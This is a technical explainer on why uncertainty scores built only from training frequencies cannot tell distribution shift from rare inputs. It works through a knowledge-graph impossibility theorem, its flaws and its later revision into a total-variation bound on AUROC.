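# Why uncertainty scores built only from input frequency cannot tell distribution shift from rare inputs

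## Rare inputs, new combinations and scores built from counts

An uncertainty score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to an input to indicate how unreliable its output on that input is likely to be. Operators use these scores to send doubtful cases to a person or to have the system decline to answer. One easy way to compute a score is to count how often something in the input, such as a word, a drug name or a postcode, appeared in the training data. The score is higher when the count is lower, because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

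A score built from counts of an input's parts ignores how those parts are combined. In patient records that pair a drug with a diagnosis, a common drug next to a common diagnosis gets a low uncertainty score, even if no patient in the training data ever took that drug for that condition. A rare diagnosis with its standard treatment gets a high score, although nothing is wrong with the record. Lee (2025), in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, stated the first problem as an impossibility theorem for knowledge graphs and later corrected the theorem. How much the argument covers depends on exactly what information a score can use, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

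A *component* is a part of an input that we can count in the training data, such as an entity, a word or the value of one feature. A *combination* is the components of an input taken together. A *novel combination* never occurred in training, although each of its components did. A *frequency-only score* is an uncertainty score computed only from the training counts of the input's components.

### Shifted inputs and merely rare ones

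*Distribution shift* is a change in the process that generates inputs between training and use. Surveys such as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) divide it into two broad kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs themselves change, for instance in style or source, as when a hospital's diagnostic model receives images from a new X-ray machine. In semantic shift, classes appear that the model never learned, such as a new disease.

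Shift is a property of a process, but a deployed system usually has to judge one input at a time. In *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, the system decides whether an input came from a process other than the one that produced the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the input $x$ came from the training distribution $P$, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution $Q$. The detector computes a number from $x$ and rejects the null hypothesis when that number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The number can be any function of the input. A popular choice is the *likelihood*, the probability or probability density that a trained generative model assigns to the input. A detector can also use counts, which are cruder.

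A *rare input* comes from the training distribution but has low probability under it. The null hypothesis is true of it, as it is of common inputs, so a detector that flags it as shifted raises a false alarm, however unusual the input looks.

To grade a detector, researchers run it on a sample of shifted inputs and on a sample of in-distribution inputs, here called *reference inputs*. The usual grade is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots true alarms against false alarms as the threshold moves, and the measure goes back to the analysis of radar systems in the 1940s. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives a definition that needs no curve. Draw one shifted input $X_1$ and one reference input $X_0$ at random and independently, and let $U$ be the score. Then

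$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(U(X_1) > U(X_0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(U(X_1) = U(X_0)\big).$$

The second term counts each tie as half, which is the average result of breaking ties by a coin flip. Suppose two shifted inputs score 3 and 2, and two reference inputs score 2 and 1. The shifted input scores higher in three of the four pairings and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. A value of 1 means that every shifted input scores higher than every reference input, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means the reverse of 1.

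Many writers drop the tie term because two finely graded scores are rarely equal. This shortcut fails badly for scores built from counts, because thousands of inputs can share the same counts and therefore the same score. The result may then depend almost entirely on how one treats ties.

AUROC needs no threshold, which is why benchmarks like *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) report it next to measures taken at one operating point. But it weights reference inputs by how often they occur, so raising a false alarm on every member of a tiny group of legitimate inputs barely lowers a detector's AUROC.

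### Knowledge graphs and the variance of an entity

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each written as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Real graphs lack many true facts, and guessing the missing ones is a standard task called link prediction. Most methods assign each entity and each relation a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use a triple's three lists to compute a score for how plausible it is. DistMult, one of the simpler models, multiplies the three lists position by position and adds up the products.

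An ordinary embedding places an entity at a single point and doesn't show how well the data support that position. In *Learning to Represent Knowledge Graphs with Gaussian Embedding*, He, Liu and colleagues (2015) replaced the point with a bell-shaped probability distribution. In their model, KG2E, each entity has a mean, which gives its position, and a variance along each dimension, which represents the uncertainty about that position. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a large comparison of embedding models, explains that KG2E scores a triple by subtracting the tail's distribution from the head's, which means subtracting the means and adding the variances, and comparing the result with the relation's distribution. The paper also mentions the number of triples observed for an entity as one factor that can influence its variance.

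There is a simple statistical reason to expect that influence. *SMI* (2026), a paper on representing medical concepts, models an embedding as the average of $n$ independent noisy observations of some true vector. If each observation has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}.$$

With four times as many observations, the formula gives a quarter of the error. Training embeddings is not the same as averaging independent samples, so the formula motivates the idea but proves nothing about a particular model. Still, a similar pattern appears in practice. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimated variances for a standard type of word embedding and found that they fell smoothly as word frequency rose. The positions of "she" and "large" were well determined, and those of "illumination" and "rigs" much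 less so. For knowledge graphs, *Augmenting and Tuning Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2019) used an algorithm to learn how strongly to regularise each entity in the FB15K benchmark. The learned strength rose with the entity's count, which fits the idea that scarce data leave high uncertainty. But it did not rise in proportion to the count, and the paper warns that assuming it does would work poorly for both rare and frequent entities.

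The tendency has at least one clear exception. In *Neural Variational Inference For Estimating Uncertainty in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Cowen-Rivers, Minervini and colleagues (2019) plotted learned variance against frequency on WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, and found that variance grew with frequency. They took this as a sign that the variances reflected how general an entity is. "Variance" can mean different things in different models. *Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model* (2017) points out that some Bayesian methods put a distribution over the embedding itself, which narrows to a point as data accumulate, while other methods learn a spread that describes a word's meaning and need not vanish. This distinction does not quite explain the WN18RR result, because the model used there does put a distribution over the embeddings, and one would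 have expected it to narrow. It is safest to say that an entity's variance tends to shrink as its frequency grows, and to check this for each trained model.

### What a score may use

The score that prompted Lee's theorem averages these variances over the two entities in a triple. If $v_{h,j}$ and $v_{t,j}$ are the variances of head $h$ and tail $t$ in dimension $j$, it is

$$U_E(h,r,t) = \frac{1}{2d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(v_{h,j} + v_{t,j}\right).$$

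The relation $r$ appears only on the left side of the equation, so replacing "born in" with "died in" between Marie Curie and Warsaw doesn't change the value, even though the first triple is true and the second is false.

A score of this type is *relation-blind*: it may use anything at all about the two entities but takes no account of the relation between them. That makes it a much more generous category than a frequency-only score built on entity counts. Two entities that each occur 500 times in training are interchangeable for the frequency-only score. A relation-blind score can treat them differently, because it has access to which entity is which. As Lee notes, even a strict rule that more frequent entities have lower variance would not force equally frequent entities to have equal variances. A relation-blind score could go further and look up whether the two entities ever shared a triple.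 The one thing it can never do is give different values to two triples that differ only in their relation. (A frequency-only score may also include the relation's own count, and then it is no longer relation-blind in the strict sense. It still has no record of which entities the relation has occurred with.)

*Coverage* supplies part of that record. It is a yes-or-no entry for each pair of entity and relation, marking whether the two occurred together in training. Lee's original paper counted an occurrence in either role, head or tail, while the revision tracks the two roles separately. Both versions describe combinations of an entity and a relation, which a list of entity counts does not contain.

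### Four cases

An input's components can be common or rare, and their combination can be one seen before or a new one, which gives four cases. The table below shows how a frequency-only score behaves in each case, assuming the score rises as counts fall. For simplicity, the components in each row are either all common or all rare.

| Components | Combination | Frequency-only score | Verdict if the aim is to detect shift |
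|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Seen | Low | Correct: an ordinary input |
| Common | Unseen | Low | A miss, if the combination comes from a changed process |
| Rare | Seen | High | False alarm on a legitimate input |
| Rare | Unseen | High | Possibly correct, but the seen combination would score the same |

The score column depends only on the first column. This is true whether or not an unseen combination points to a changed process, which the table leaves open by using "if" and "possibly".

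The high score in the third row is wrong only if the aim is to detect shift. If the aim is to predict where the model will make mistakes, a high score on a rare input may be sensible, since the model had little to learn from. Lee's original experiments counted triples with a rare entity among the cases to detect, together with novel combinations of frequent entities. Under that labelling, a high score in the third row is correct. Any figure for how well such a score performs therefore depends on whether rare inputs are labelled as cases to detect.

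### One hundred pairs

A small example makes the miss and the false alarm exact. Suppose each input has two components, and the training data consist of 100 pairs:

| Pair | Times in training | Count of each component |
|---|---|---|
| $(a_1, b_1)$ | 49 | 49 |
| $(a_2, b_2)$ | 49 | 49 |
| $(a_3, b_3)$ | 2 | 2 |

Let the reference inputs follow these same proportions. After training, a different process starts producing $(a_1, b_2)$ and $(a_2, b_1)$, each half the time. Neither pair occurred before, but each of their components occurred 49 times.

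If the score is the average of the inverse counts, the two common pairs and the two novel pairs all get 1/49, about 0.02. The highest score, 1/2, goes to $(a_3, b_3)$, which is rare but legitimate. The pair $(a_1, b_3)$, which also never occurred in training, would score about 0.26, so this score would rank an unseen pair as less uncertain than a seen one.

Now compare a random novel pair with a random reference input. With probability 0.98 the reference input is one of the common pairs, the scores tie, and the comparison earns half a point. With probability 0.02 it is $(a_3, b_3)$, which outscores the novel pair, and the comparison earns nothing. So

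$$\text{AUROC} = 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.49.$$

That is slightly worse than chance. On these inputs, a frequency-only score can take only two values, one for counts of 49 and one for counts of 2. Reversing the score, so that frequent components count as suspicious, raises the AUROC only to 0.51, the highest any frequency-only score can reach here.

The detector's AUROC of 0.49 is close to chance, but at a working threshold it does worse than chance. At any threshold between 0.02 and 0.5, it always flags $(a_3, b_3)$ and never flags the novel pairs, so every alarm is false. If the threshold is low enough to catch the novel pairs, the detector flags everything.

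The inputs contain the information needed to separate the two groups, but nearly all of it is lost when they are reduced to counts. We can measure this loss with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between the novel pairs and the reference pairs is 1, since no pair belongs to both groups. When each pair is replaced by its two counts, the distance drops to 0.02, all of which is due to $(a_3, b_3)$.

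In a knowledge graph, whether it helps to know which components they are, and not only how often each occurred, depends on what $a$ and $b$ stand for. If $a$ is the head entity and $b$ the tail, with a single relation in every triple, a relation-blind score can use whether the two entities ever appeared together, and it reaches an AUROC of 1. If $a$ is the head entity and $b$ the relation, with the same tail in every triple, a relation-blind score can use only $a$. Each of $a_1$ and $a_2$ appears about as often in novel triples as in reference triples, so the best AUROC is again 0.51.

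## The 2025 impossibility theorem, premise by premise

Lee (2025), in *Decomposing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, started from a gap in the performance of existing methods for assigning uncertainty to triples. These methods reached an AUROC of 0.99 when the shifted triples were random corruptions, in which a random entity replaces the true tail, but only 0.52 to 0.64 on a split meant to imitate the arrival of new facts over time. Lee attributed the gap to the entity variances, which stay the same when a well-known entity appears in an unfamiliar role.

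Lee posted this preprint on 26 December 2025 and a second version on 1 January 2026. In a later revision, retitled *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, Lee replaced the theorem and withdrew several of the results. This revision came out after 20 January 2026, when the preprint's public record still listed the second version as the latest.

### The claim and the proof

Lee distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar triple, emerging entities and novel contexts. In an emerging entity, at least one of the triple's two entities is rare or new. In a novel context, both entities are common, but at least one of them never occurred with the triple's relation in training. The theorem is about novel contexts only.

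Let $n(e)$ be the number of training triples that contain entity $e$, and $\sigma_e^2$ its learned variance. The theorem covers every score of the form

$$U(h,r,t) = f(\sigma_h^2, \sigma_t^2),$$

where $f$ can be an average, a maximum, a learned combination or anything else. On novel contexts, Lee claimed, every such score has

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + O(\epsilon).$$

The term $O(\epsilon)$ stands for at most some fixed multiple of $\epsilon$, a small tolerance that enters through the third of these assumptions:

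- A1: if $n(e_1) > n(e_2)$, then $\sigma_{e_1}^2 < \sigma_{e_2}^2$. More frequent entities have lower variance.
- A2: in every reference triple, both entities occurred with that triple's relation in training.
- A3: for every novel triple $(h,r,t)$ there is a reference triple $(h',r',t')$ with $|n(h)-n(h')| \le \epsilon_h$ and $|n(t)-n(t')| \le \epsilon_t$. In other words, every novel triple has a frequency-matched counterpart.

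The proof takes four steps. First, Lee inferred from A1 that variance is a decreasing function of frequency, $\sigma_e^2 = g(n(e))$. Second, A3 supplies a counterpart for each novel triple. Third, since the counts nearly agree, the scores should nearly agree as well:

$$f\big(g(n(h)),\, g(n(t))\big) \approx f\big(g(n(h')),\, g(n(t'))\big).$$

Fourth, Lee concluded that the scores of novel and reference triples have approximately the same distribution. Comparing a novel triple with a reference triple is then like comparing two reference triples, so the AUROC is about 1/2.

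None of these steps uses A2. Lee needed it for a companion theorem about coverage. In the experiments it holds by definition, because Lee put a triple in the reference class only if both of its entities had coverage.

### Variance is not a function of frequency

The first step, writing $\sigma_e^2 = g(n(e))$, does not follow from A1, because it requires equally frequent entities to have equal variances and A1 allows their variances to differ.

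The measured variances don't fit the equation either. Lee reported Spearman correlations between frequency and variance of −0.85 on FB15k-237, −0.74 on WN18RR and −0.82 on YAGO3-10, a graph of facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, so all three numbers would be −1 if variance were a strictly decreasing function of frequency. The trends are strong, but entities of similar frequency can still differ considerably in variance. Even the direction of the trend depends more on the trained model than on the graph, since Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found that variance rose with frequency on WN18RR.

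The gap matters more than a correlation of −0.85 might suggest, because the theorem allows any $f$. Learned variances have many decimal places, so two entities will rarely share exactly the same one. A contrived $f$ could therefore identify an entity from its variance. Suppose the novel contexts all involve politicians and the reference triples all involve films, with identical counts in the two groups. Then A1 and A3 can both hold exactly, and an $f$ that assigns one score to the politicians' variances and another to the films' separates the groups perfectly.

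Nobody would design such a score by hand, though a flexible classifier trained on the variances might learn something close to it. An impossibility result about every $f$ must cover it. Lee's first step implicitly replaces this large class, which includes nearly all relation-blind scores, with the much smaller class of frequency-only scores.

### Nearly equal scores can still be in order

Even if we grant the first step and consider only scores built from counts, the third step needs $f$ and $g$ to be smooth, so that a small change in a count makes only a small change in the score. Lee noted in passing that the error depends on "the smoothness of f and g", but smoothness is not among the three assumptions. The theorem's wording allows a score that jumps from 0 to 1 between counts of 499 and 500.

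A fixed tolerance also has very different effects at different frequencies. If variance falls as one over the count, going from one occurrence to two halves it, while going from 500 to 501 changes it by about 0.2%. Counts are whole numbers, so any tolerance below 1 requires an exact match, and the smallest tolerance Lee tested was 1. At a tolerance of 1, the bound is 1/2 plus an unspecified constant, so it rules out nothing unless the constant is below 1/2.

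Smoothness would not be enough anyway, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every novel triple scored 0.501 and every reference triple 0.500, the AUROC would be 1, although no two scores would differ by more than 0.001. An AUROC near 1/2 requires the two groups of scores to be thoroughly mixed, which the third step does not guarantee.

### One counterpart is not a distribution

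The proof fails at the fourth step, even if one grants the other three and assumes that matched triples have exactly equal scores. A3 guarantees that each novel triple has at least one counterpart among the reference triples, but it doesn't limit how unusual that counterpart may be. A single reference triple could match thousands of novel ones while nearly all the other reference triples had quite different counts. AUROC compares a novel triple with a randomly drawn reference triple, which will seldom be its counterpart.

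Lee makes this objection in the revision and gives an example in which every novel input has an exact match and a score still reaches 0.99. The revised result replaces A3 with a condition on the two distributions as wholes.

The original argument also left out ties. Lee wrote AUROC as the probability that the shifted input scores strictly higher, and took this to be 1/2 for two draws from the same distribution, which is true only if ties never happen. Counting each tie as half repairs this part of the proof without changing its conclusion. In the companion theorem, a fraction $\rho$ of the emerging-entity triples had the same coverage score as every reference triple, namely zero. Lee gave the AUROC of coverage as $1-\rho$, but with ties counted as half it is $1-\rho/2$. With Lee's measured $\rho$ of 0.41, the correct value is 0.795, not 0.59.

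The theorem's claim is also weaker in its formal statement than in the surrounding prose. As stated in the main text, the theorem is that some distribution of novel contexts exists on which these scores do no better than near chance. Such a distribution is easy to construct by keeping the entity pairs of the reference triples and giving them new relations. In the abstract, however, Lee applied the result to novel contexts in general, and after the proof wrote that "any function f of entity-level statistics fails". Someone running a deployed system can infer very little from one bad distribution about the novel contexts the system will actually meet.

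Lee anticipated some of this in the second version, acknowledging that the correlations fall short of strict monotonicity and suggesting that the theorem be read as "qualitative insights under idealized conditions". That seems a fair reading of the underlying idea, but it gives up the impossibility. It leaves an expectation about how typical scores will behave, which has to rest on the experiments.

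### How good the matches were

Lee reported in the abstract that 100% of novel-context triples had frequency-matched counterparts, and described the overlap as complete on all three graphs. The appendix gives 100% only for FB15k-237, at every tolerance from 1 to 100. At a tolerance of 10, the figure is 98.3% for WN18RR and 99.7% for YAGO3-10.

The tolerance is a bigger problem than the missing percentage points. WN18RR has 86,835 training triples and 40,943 entities. Each triple contains two entities, so the average entity occurs about four times. With a tolerance of 10, an entity seen once counts as a match for an entity seen eleven times. Under the one-over-the-count rule, the first would have eleven times the variance of the second, so it is hard to describe the two as nearly equal.

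Lee also searched the wrong set of triples for matches. The AUROC compares novel test triples with reference test triples, of which FB15k-237 has about 13,000, but Lee looked for counterparts among the 272,115 training triples. A pool about twenty times as large is much more likely to contain at least one triple with similar counts. Lee concluded that the near-perfect match rates reflect "a fundamental property of knowledge graph structure" and that the theorem's bound was tight. Even a perfect rate among the reference test triples would not have shown this, because of the flaw in the fourth step.

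### The split and the frequency signal

Most of the detailed evidence comes from FB15k-237, a revised form of the FB15K benchmark with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 20,466 test triples. The triples have no dates, so Lee imitated change over time by sorting the test triples using training counts. A triple was an emerging-entity case if its rarer entity fell below the 10th percentile of entity frequencies. It was a novel context if both entities were at or above that cutoff but at least one had never occurred with the relation. The rest were reference triples. Lee reasoned that older entities accumulate more facts and that established entities form new relationships over time.

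On this split, the frequency signal had an AUROC of 0.826 for emerging entities and 0.421 for novel contexts, as one would expect if counts can identify rare entities but not unfamiliar combinations of common ones. The 0.421 is more informative because Lee did not define novel contexts by differences in frequency above the cutoff. Lee did define emerging entities by a frequency cutoff, so a frequency-based score was bound to do well on them. Coverage has a similar advantage on novel contexts, where its perfect score follows from the definition of the class.

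The AUROC of 0.421 is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Since $f$ can be any function, the theorem also covers the reversed score, which has an AUROC of 0.579. That is weak but clearly better than chance, on a graph where Lee reported perfect matching at a tolerance of 1. The constant in $O(\epsilon)$ is unspecified, so it can always be made large enough to cover the excess over 0.5, but the bound then predicts very little.

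Lee explained the low value by saying that entities in novel contexts were more frequent than those in reference triples. But the paper's own statistics show that they were less frequent, with a mean count of 35.1 and a median of 28, compared with 44.7 and 37 for entities in reference triples. If these figures are right, a score that rises as frequency falls should rank novel contexts higher, giving an AUROC above 0.5.

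The discrepancy may arise because these averages count each distinct entity once, while AUROC compares triples, in which a frequent entity can appear many times. Elsewhere in the appendix, Lee analyzed 20,000 in-distribution triples from the same graph and reported a mean count of 583 for the tails of those the detector classified correctly. An average of 44.7 over triples would be hard to reconcile with that figure. This is a guess about how Lee computed the statistics, though, and the appendix adds to the confusion by listing AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.48 where the main results have 0.826 and 0.421.

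### Why the other methods did badly

Entity frequency partly explains the 0.99 on random corruptions. The average entity in FB15k-237 occurs in about 37 training triples, and Lee's analysis found the same mean for the random replacement tails. The mean was 583 for the genuine tails that the detector classified correctly. Frequent entities dominate real triples, so a random replacement usually swaps a common entity for a much rarer one. A detector can therefore detect many corruptions from frequency alone, without learning which relations suit which entities. This supports Lee's view that random corruptions are a poor test for unfamiliar combinations.

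However, the theorem cannot explain the drop to between 0.52 and 0.64, because several of the methods Lee compared are outside its scope. One is UKGE, introduced in *Embedding Uncertain Knowledge Graphs* (2018). It learns embeddings of entities and relations from confidence scores attached to whole facts, so its estimate for a triple depends on the relation and is not a function of two entity variances. Another method, deep ensembles, trains several copies of a model and measures how much their predictions for a query disagree. Those predictions also depend on the relation.

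If methods that use the relation also score poorly on novel contexts, ignoring the relation can't be the whole cause. Perhaps none of the methods represents unfamiliar combinations well. Another possible cause is that the test triples are true, so a good model should give them low uncertainty whether or not the combination is new. Lee's comparison does not separate these explanations. There is also some doubt about what Lee ran as UKGE, since the model needs confidence scores and FB15k-237 has none. In the revision, Lee says that such a benchmark requires an explicit adaptation before the result can be called an implementation of UKGE.

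### What Lee withdrew

The revision includes an appendix that goes through claims from the earlier versions that Lee could not reconcile or reproduce. One problem is that the second version sorted the same FB15k-237 test set in two incompatible ways:

| Class | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Novel contexts | 5,678 | 5,193 |
| Emerging entities | 1,317 | 2,223 |
| Reference triples | 13,471 | 13,050 |
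| Total | 20,466 | 20,466 |

Both columns add up to the right total, so the discrepancy is not an error in a single cell. The second version also gave the same mean and median frequencies for both sets of classes, although the emerging-entity class is about two-thirds larger in one set than in the other. Another table listed the shifted triples as roughly 94% novel contexts and 6% emerging entities, but the counts above imply 81% and 19% or 70% and 30%, depending on which set is used.

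The proportions affect the results because the overall AUROC for a mixture of shifted inputs is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by each group's share. With AUROCs of 0.421 for novel contexts and 0.826 for emerging entities, the frequency signal's overall AUROC would be 0.45, 0.50 or 0.54, depending on which of the three compositions is correct. The same signal could therefore appear worse than chance, at chance or slightly useful, even though its value for each triple stays the same.

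Another withdrawn figure, in the abstract, was Lee's claim that a system using the paper's combined score, CAGP, could cut errors by 43% by declining to answer the 15% most uncertain queries. Accuracy supposedly rose from 62.3% on all queries to 78.4% on the ones it answered. Out of 1,000 queries, the system would get 623 right if it answered them all. Even if all 150 queries it declined were ones it would have got wrong, its accuracy would be 623/850, or 73.3%. Reaching 78.4% would take about 666 correct answers, 43 more than the system has. The largest possible reduction in the error rate is about 29%. The same table listed 73.5% for coverage alone, which also exceeds the 73.3% limit, though only slightly.

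Lee had also wrongly classed box embeddings as relation-blind. These models represent each entity as a box-shaped region of space. In the version for uncertain knowledge graphs, each relation shifts and rescales the boxes before the model compares them, so a triple's uncertainty can change with the relation and the theorem does not apply.

The revision is also stricter about the word "temporal". Lee now says that nobody should call a partition by frequency a timestamp-based evaluation. The second version's conclusion listed evaluation on dated graphs such as ICEWS as work still to be done, even though its appendix reported results on ICEWS14, a graph of dated political events, using October to December 2014 as the future period.

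Lee did not reproduce the original results. For the revised study, Lee trained new models and archived their predictions, but writes that these files do not recover the "missing provenance of the historical results". Nobody can therefore currently trace the reported 0.826, the 0.421 or the gap between 0.99 and 0.52 to 0.64 to a run. These numbers fit the idea that counts miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar entities, but are weak evidence for it.

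## When frequency-matched counterparts defeat a score

In the revised paper, Lee keeps the idea of the 2025 theorem but replaces its premise, which required one similar reference triple for every novel one. The new version compares how often each set of counts occurs among novel inputs and among reference inputs. The resulting bound holds for every score, smooth or not, and needs no assumption about how an entity's variance depends on its frequency.

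### The bound and its proof

Let $Z$ stand for everything about an input that a score may use. For a frequency-only score, $Z$ is the list of the input's component counts. For a relation-blind score, $Z$ can be the identities of the two entities. Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of $Z$ among reference inputs, $Q_1$ its distribution among shifted inputs, and $\varepsilon$ the total variation distance between the two. Lee proves that every score $U = f(Z)$ satisfies

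$$\left|\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

A distance of 0.1, for example, confines the AUROC to the range from 0.405 to 0.595.

The proof splits each distribution into a part that the two have in common and a remainder. For every value $z$, take the smaller of $Q_0(z)$ and $Q_1(z)$. The total amount by which $Q_1$ exceeds $Q_0$, added up over the values where it is larger, is exactly $\varepsilon$. Since the probabilities in $Q_1$ add up to 1, the smaller values must add up to $1-\varepsilon$. Rescale this common part into a distribution $C$, and rescale what is left of $Q_0$ and of $Q_1$, each of mass $\varepsilon$, into distributions $R_0$ and $R_1$. Then

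$$Q_i(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,C(z) + \varepsilon\,R_i(z) \quad \text{for } i = 0 \text{ and } i = 1.$$

We can therefore draw a reference input's features in two stages. We first toss a biased coin that lands on "common" with probability $1-\varepsilon$, then draw the features from $C$ if it does and from $R_0$ if it doesn't. We draw a shifted input's features the same way, but with its own coin and with $R_1$ in place of $R_0$.

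Both coins land on "common" with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. In that case both sets of features come from $C$, neither input is more likely than the other to have the higher score, and the comparison earns 1/2 on average once ties count as half. In all other cases it earns something between 0 and 1. Hence

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^2 \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^2,$$

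and expanding the square gives the bound. (If $\varepsilon$ is 0 or 1, one of the pieces is empty and the result is immediate.)

Lee does not claim that this argument is new. The upper half of the bound was already used in research on detecting machine-written text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) credits it to Sadasivan and colleagues. Their derivation uses the ROC curve. At any threshold, the true alarm rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most $\varepsilon$, so the whole curve lies on or below the line $\min(x+\varepsilon, 1)$. The area under that line is $1/2 + \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2/2$.

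### How close a score can get to the bound

A score with three possible values reaches the bound exactly. In both groups, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs scores 0. The remaining reference inputs score −1, and the remaining shifted inputs score 1. When a shifted input is compared with a reference input, the shifted one scores higher unless both score 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both score 0 in 81% of comparisons, so the AUROC is $0.81 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.19 = 0.595$. Reversing the score gives 0.405.

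Other cases fall short of the bound. In the example of one hundred pairs from the first section, the distance between the counts was 0.02, so the bound permits an AUROC of up to 0.5198, but the best frequency-only score reached only 0.51. All the novel pairs had counts of 49, as did nearly all the reference pairs. The remainder $R_1$ therefore consisted of the same counts as the common part, and drawing from it produced mostly ties. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the best possible detector attains the bound for any two distributions. The example shows that this is false for AUROC, although it is true of the gap between the true and false alarm rates at one well-chosen threshold.

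There is also a simple guarantee in the other direction. Take the event on which the two distributions differ most, and give a score of 1 to inputs in that event and 0 to all others. The AUROC is then $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. The best score that anyone could build from $Z$ therefore always lies between

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

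So $\varepsilon$ nearly determines how well the best score built from these features can do. If it is close to 0, all such scores are close to chance. If it is close to 1, some score works very well, but choosing it requires knowing what the shifted inputs look like.

### Identical features

If $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and every score built from $Z$ has an AUROC of exactly 1/2. Lee states this as a corollary for knowledge graphs. When novel and reference triples have the same distribution of head–tail pairs and differ only in their relations, every score that ignores the relation performs at chance.

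Matching the counts is easier than matching the entities, but it defeats fewer scores. In the earlier example of politicians and films, the distance between the two sets of counts is 0 but between the two sets of entities it is 1, so a relation-blind score can succeed where every frequency-only score fails. A frequency-only score cannot succeed where every relation-blind score fails, because applying any fixed function to the features, such as replacing each entity by its count, never increases the distance between the groups.

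Lee limits the bound to triples whose two entities are fixed in advance. In link prediction, the system often starts from a head and a relation, such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?), and predicts the tail. A score that uses the variance of the predicted tail depends indirectly on the relation, because the relation affects which tail the system predicts. Matching the heads and the true tails therefore does not constrain the score.

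### Why one counterpart for each input is not enough

The bound depends on how much probability the two groups put on the same features. Those probabilities can easily be dissimilar even when every novel input has a counterpart.

In Lee's counterexample, a feature equals 1 for 1% of reference inputs and 99% of novel inputs, and 0 for the rest. Both values occur among the reference inputs, so every novel input has an exact match there. Lee's original check, which searched for the nearest match to each novel triple, would have given a match rate of 100%. Yet a novel input scores higher than a reference input in $0.99 \times 0.99 = 98.01\%$ of comparisons and ties in 1.98%, so the AUROC is 0.99.

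A frequency score can also separate the two groups when their counts match only approximately. Suppose that reference inputs have even counts from 2 to 100, novel inputs have odd counts from 1 to 99, and each count is equally common within its group. Every novel count is within 1 of a reference count, but the groups have no count in common, so $\varepsilon = 1$, and a score that is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even counts has an AUROC of 1. Nobody would use that score, however, and the inverse count, which people do use, has an AUROC of only 0.51 on the same inputs.

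So in this case approximate matching defeats the ordinary score but not the contrived one. We can make this precise by looking at a particular score's values instead of its features. A score's AUROC differs from 1/2 by at most the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that fall below the threshold. For the inverse count, that gap is 0.02. This improves on Lee's intuition about smoothness because it covers the scores people use and is not meant to cover every conceivable $f$.

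The last mistake is to match the components one at a time. Suppose that every entity occurs either 10 or 500 times. Half the reference triples join two rare entities, and the other half join two common ones. Every novel triple joins a rare entity to a common one, and the rare entity is the head in half of them. Heads have the same distribution of counts in both groups, and so do tails. The average of the inverse counts has an AUROC of 0.5, but the inverse count of the rarer entity has an AUROC of 0.75, and the absolute difference between the two counts separates the groups completely.

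The same thing happens in an example that Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives for a different purpose. Li studies when a model that is right on its training data must also be right on new combinations, and requires that every input to every single step of the computation occur somewhere in training. In the example, the inputs are three binary digits, and training covers all eight combinations except 100 and 110. Every digit value occurs in training at every position. If each training input occurs once, the counts are as follows:

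| Input | Counts of its three digits | Average inverse count |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 010 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.36 |
| 001, 011 | 4, 3, 4 | 0.28 |
| 101, 111 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.36 |
| 100, 110 (unseen) | 2, 3, 2 | 0.44 |

Each count in the last row also appears at the same position in some training input, but no training input has all three. A plain frequency-only score ranks both unseen combinations above every seen input, so its AUROC is 1. An unfamiliar combination of familiar pieces therefore does not always make such a score fail. Li's theorem needs only a condition on whether the pieces occurred, not how often.

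### From an observed AUROC back to a distance

The bound also works in reverse. In Lee's first experiments, the frequency signal had an AUROC of 0.421 on novel contexts, which is 0.079 away from chance. The distance must then satisfy $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2/2 \ge 0.079$, so

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \sqrt{1 - 2 \times 0.079} \approx 0.08.$$

With more than 5,000 novel and 13,000 reference triples, sampling error in the AUROC is around 0.005, too small to explain the difference. If the historical number is correct, novel and reference triples differed in frequency despite the perfect match rate. The reported mean entity frequencies of 35.1 and 44.7 also suggest a difference, but in the opposite direction from the AUROC, as the previous section explained.

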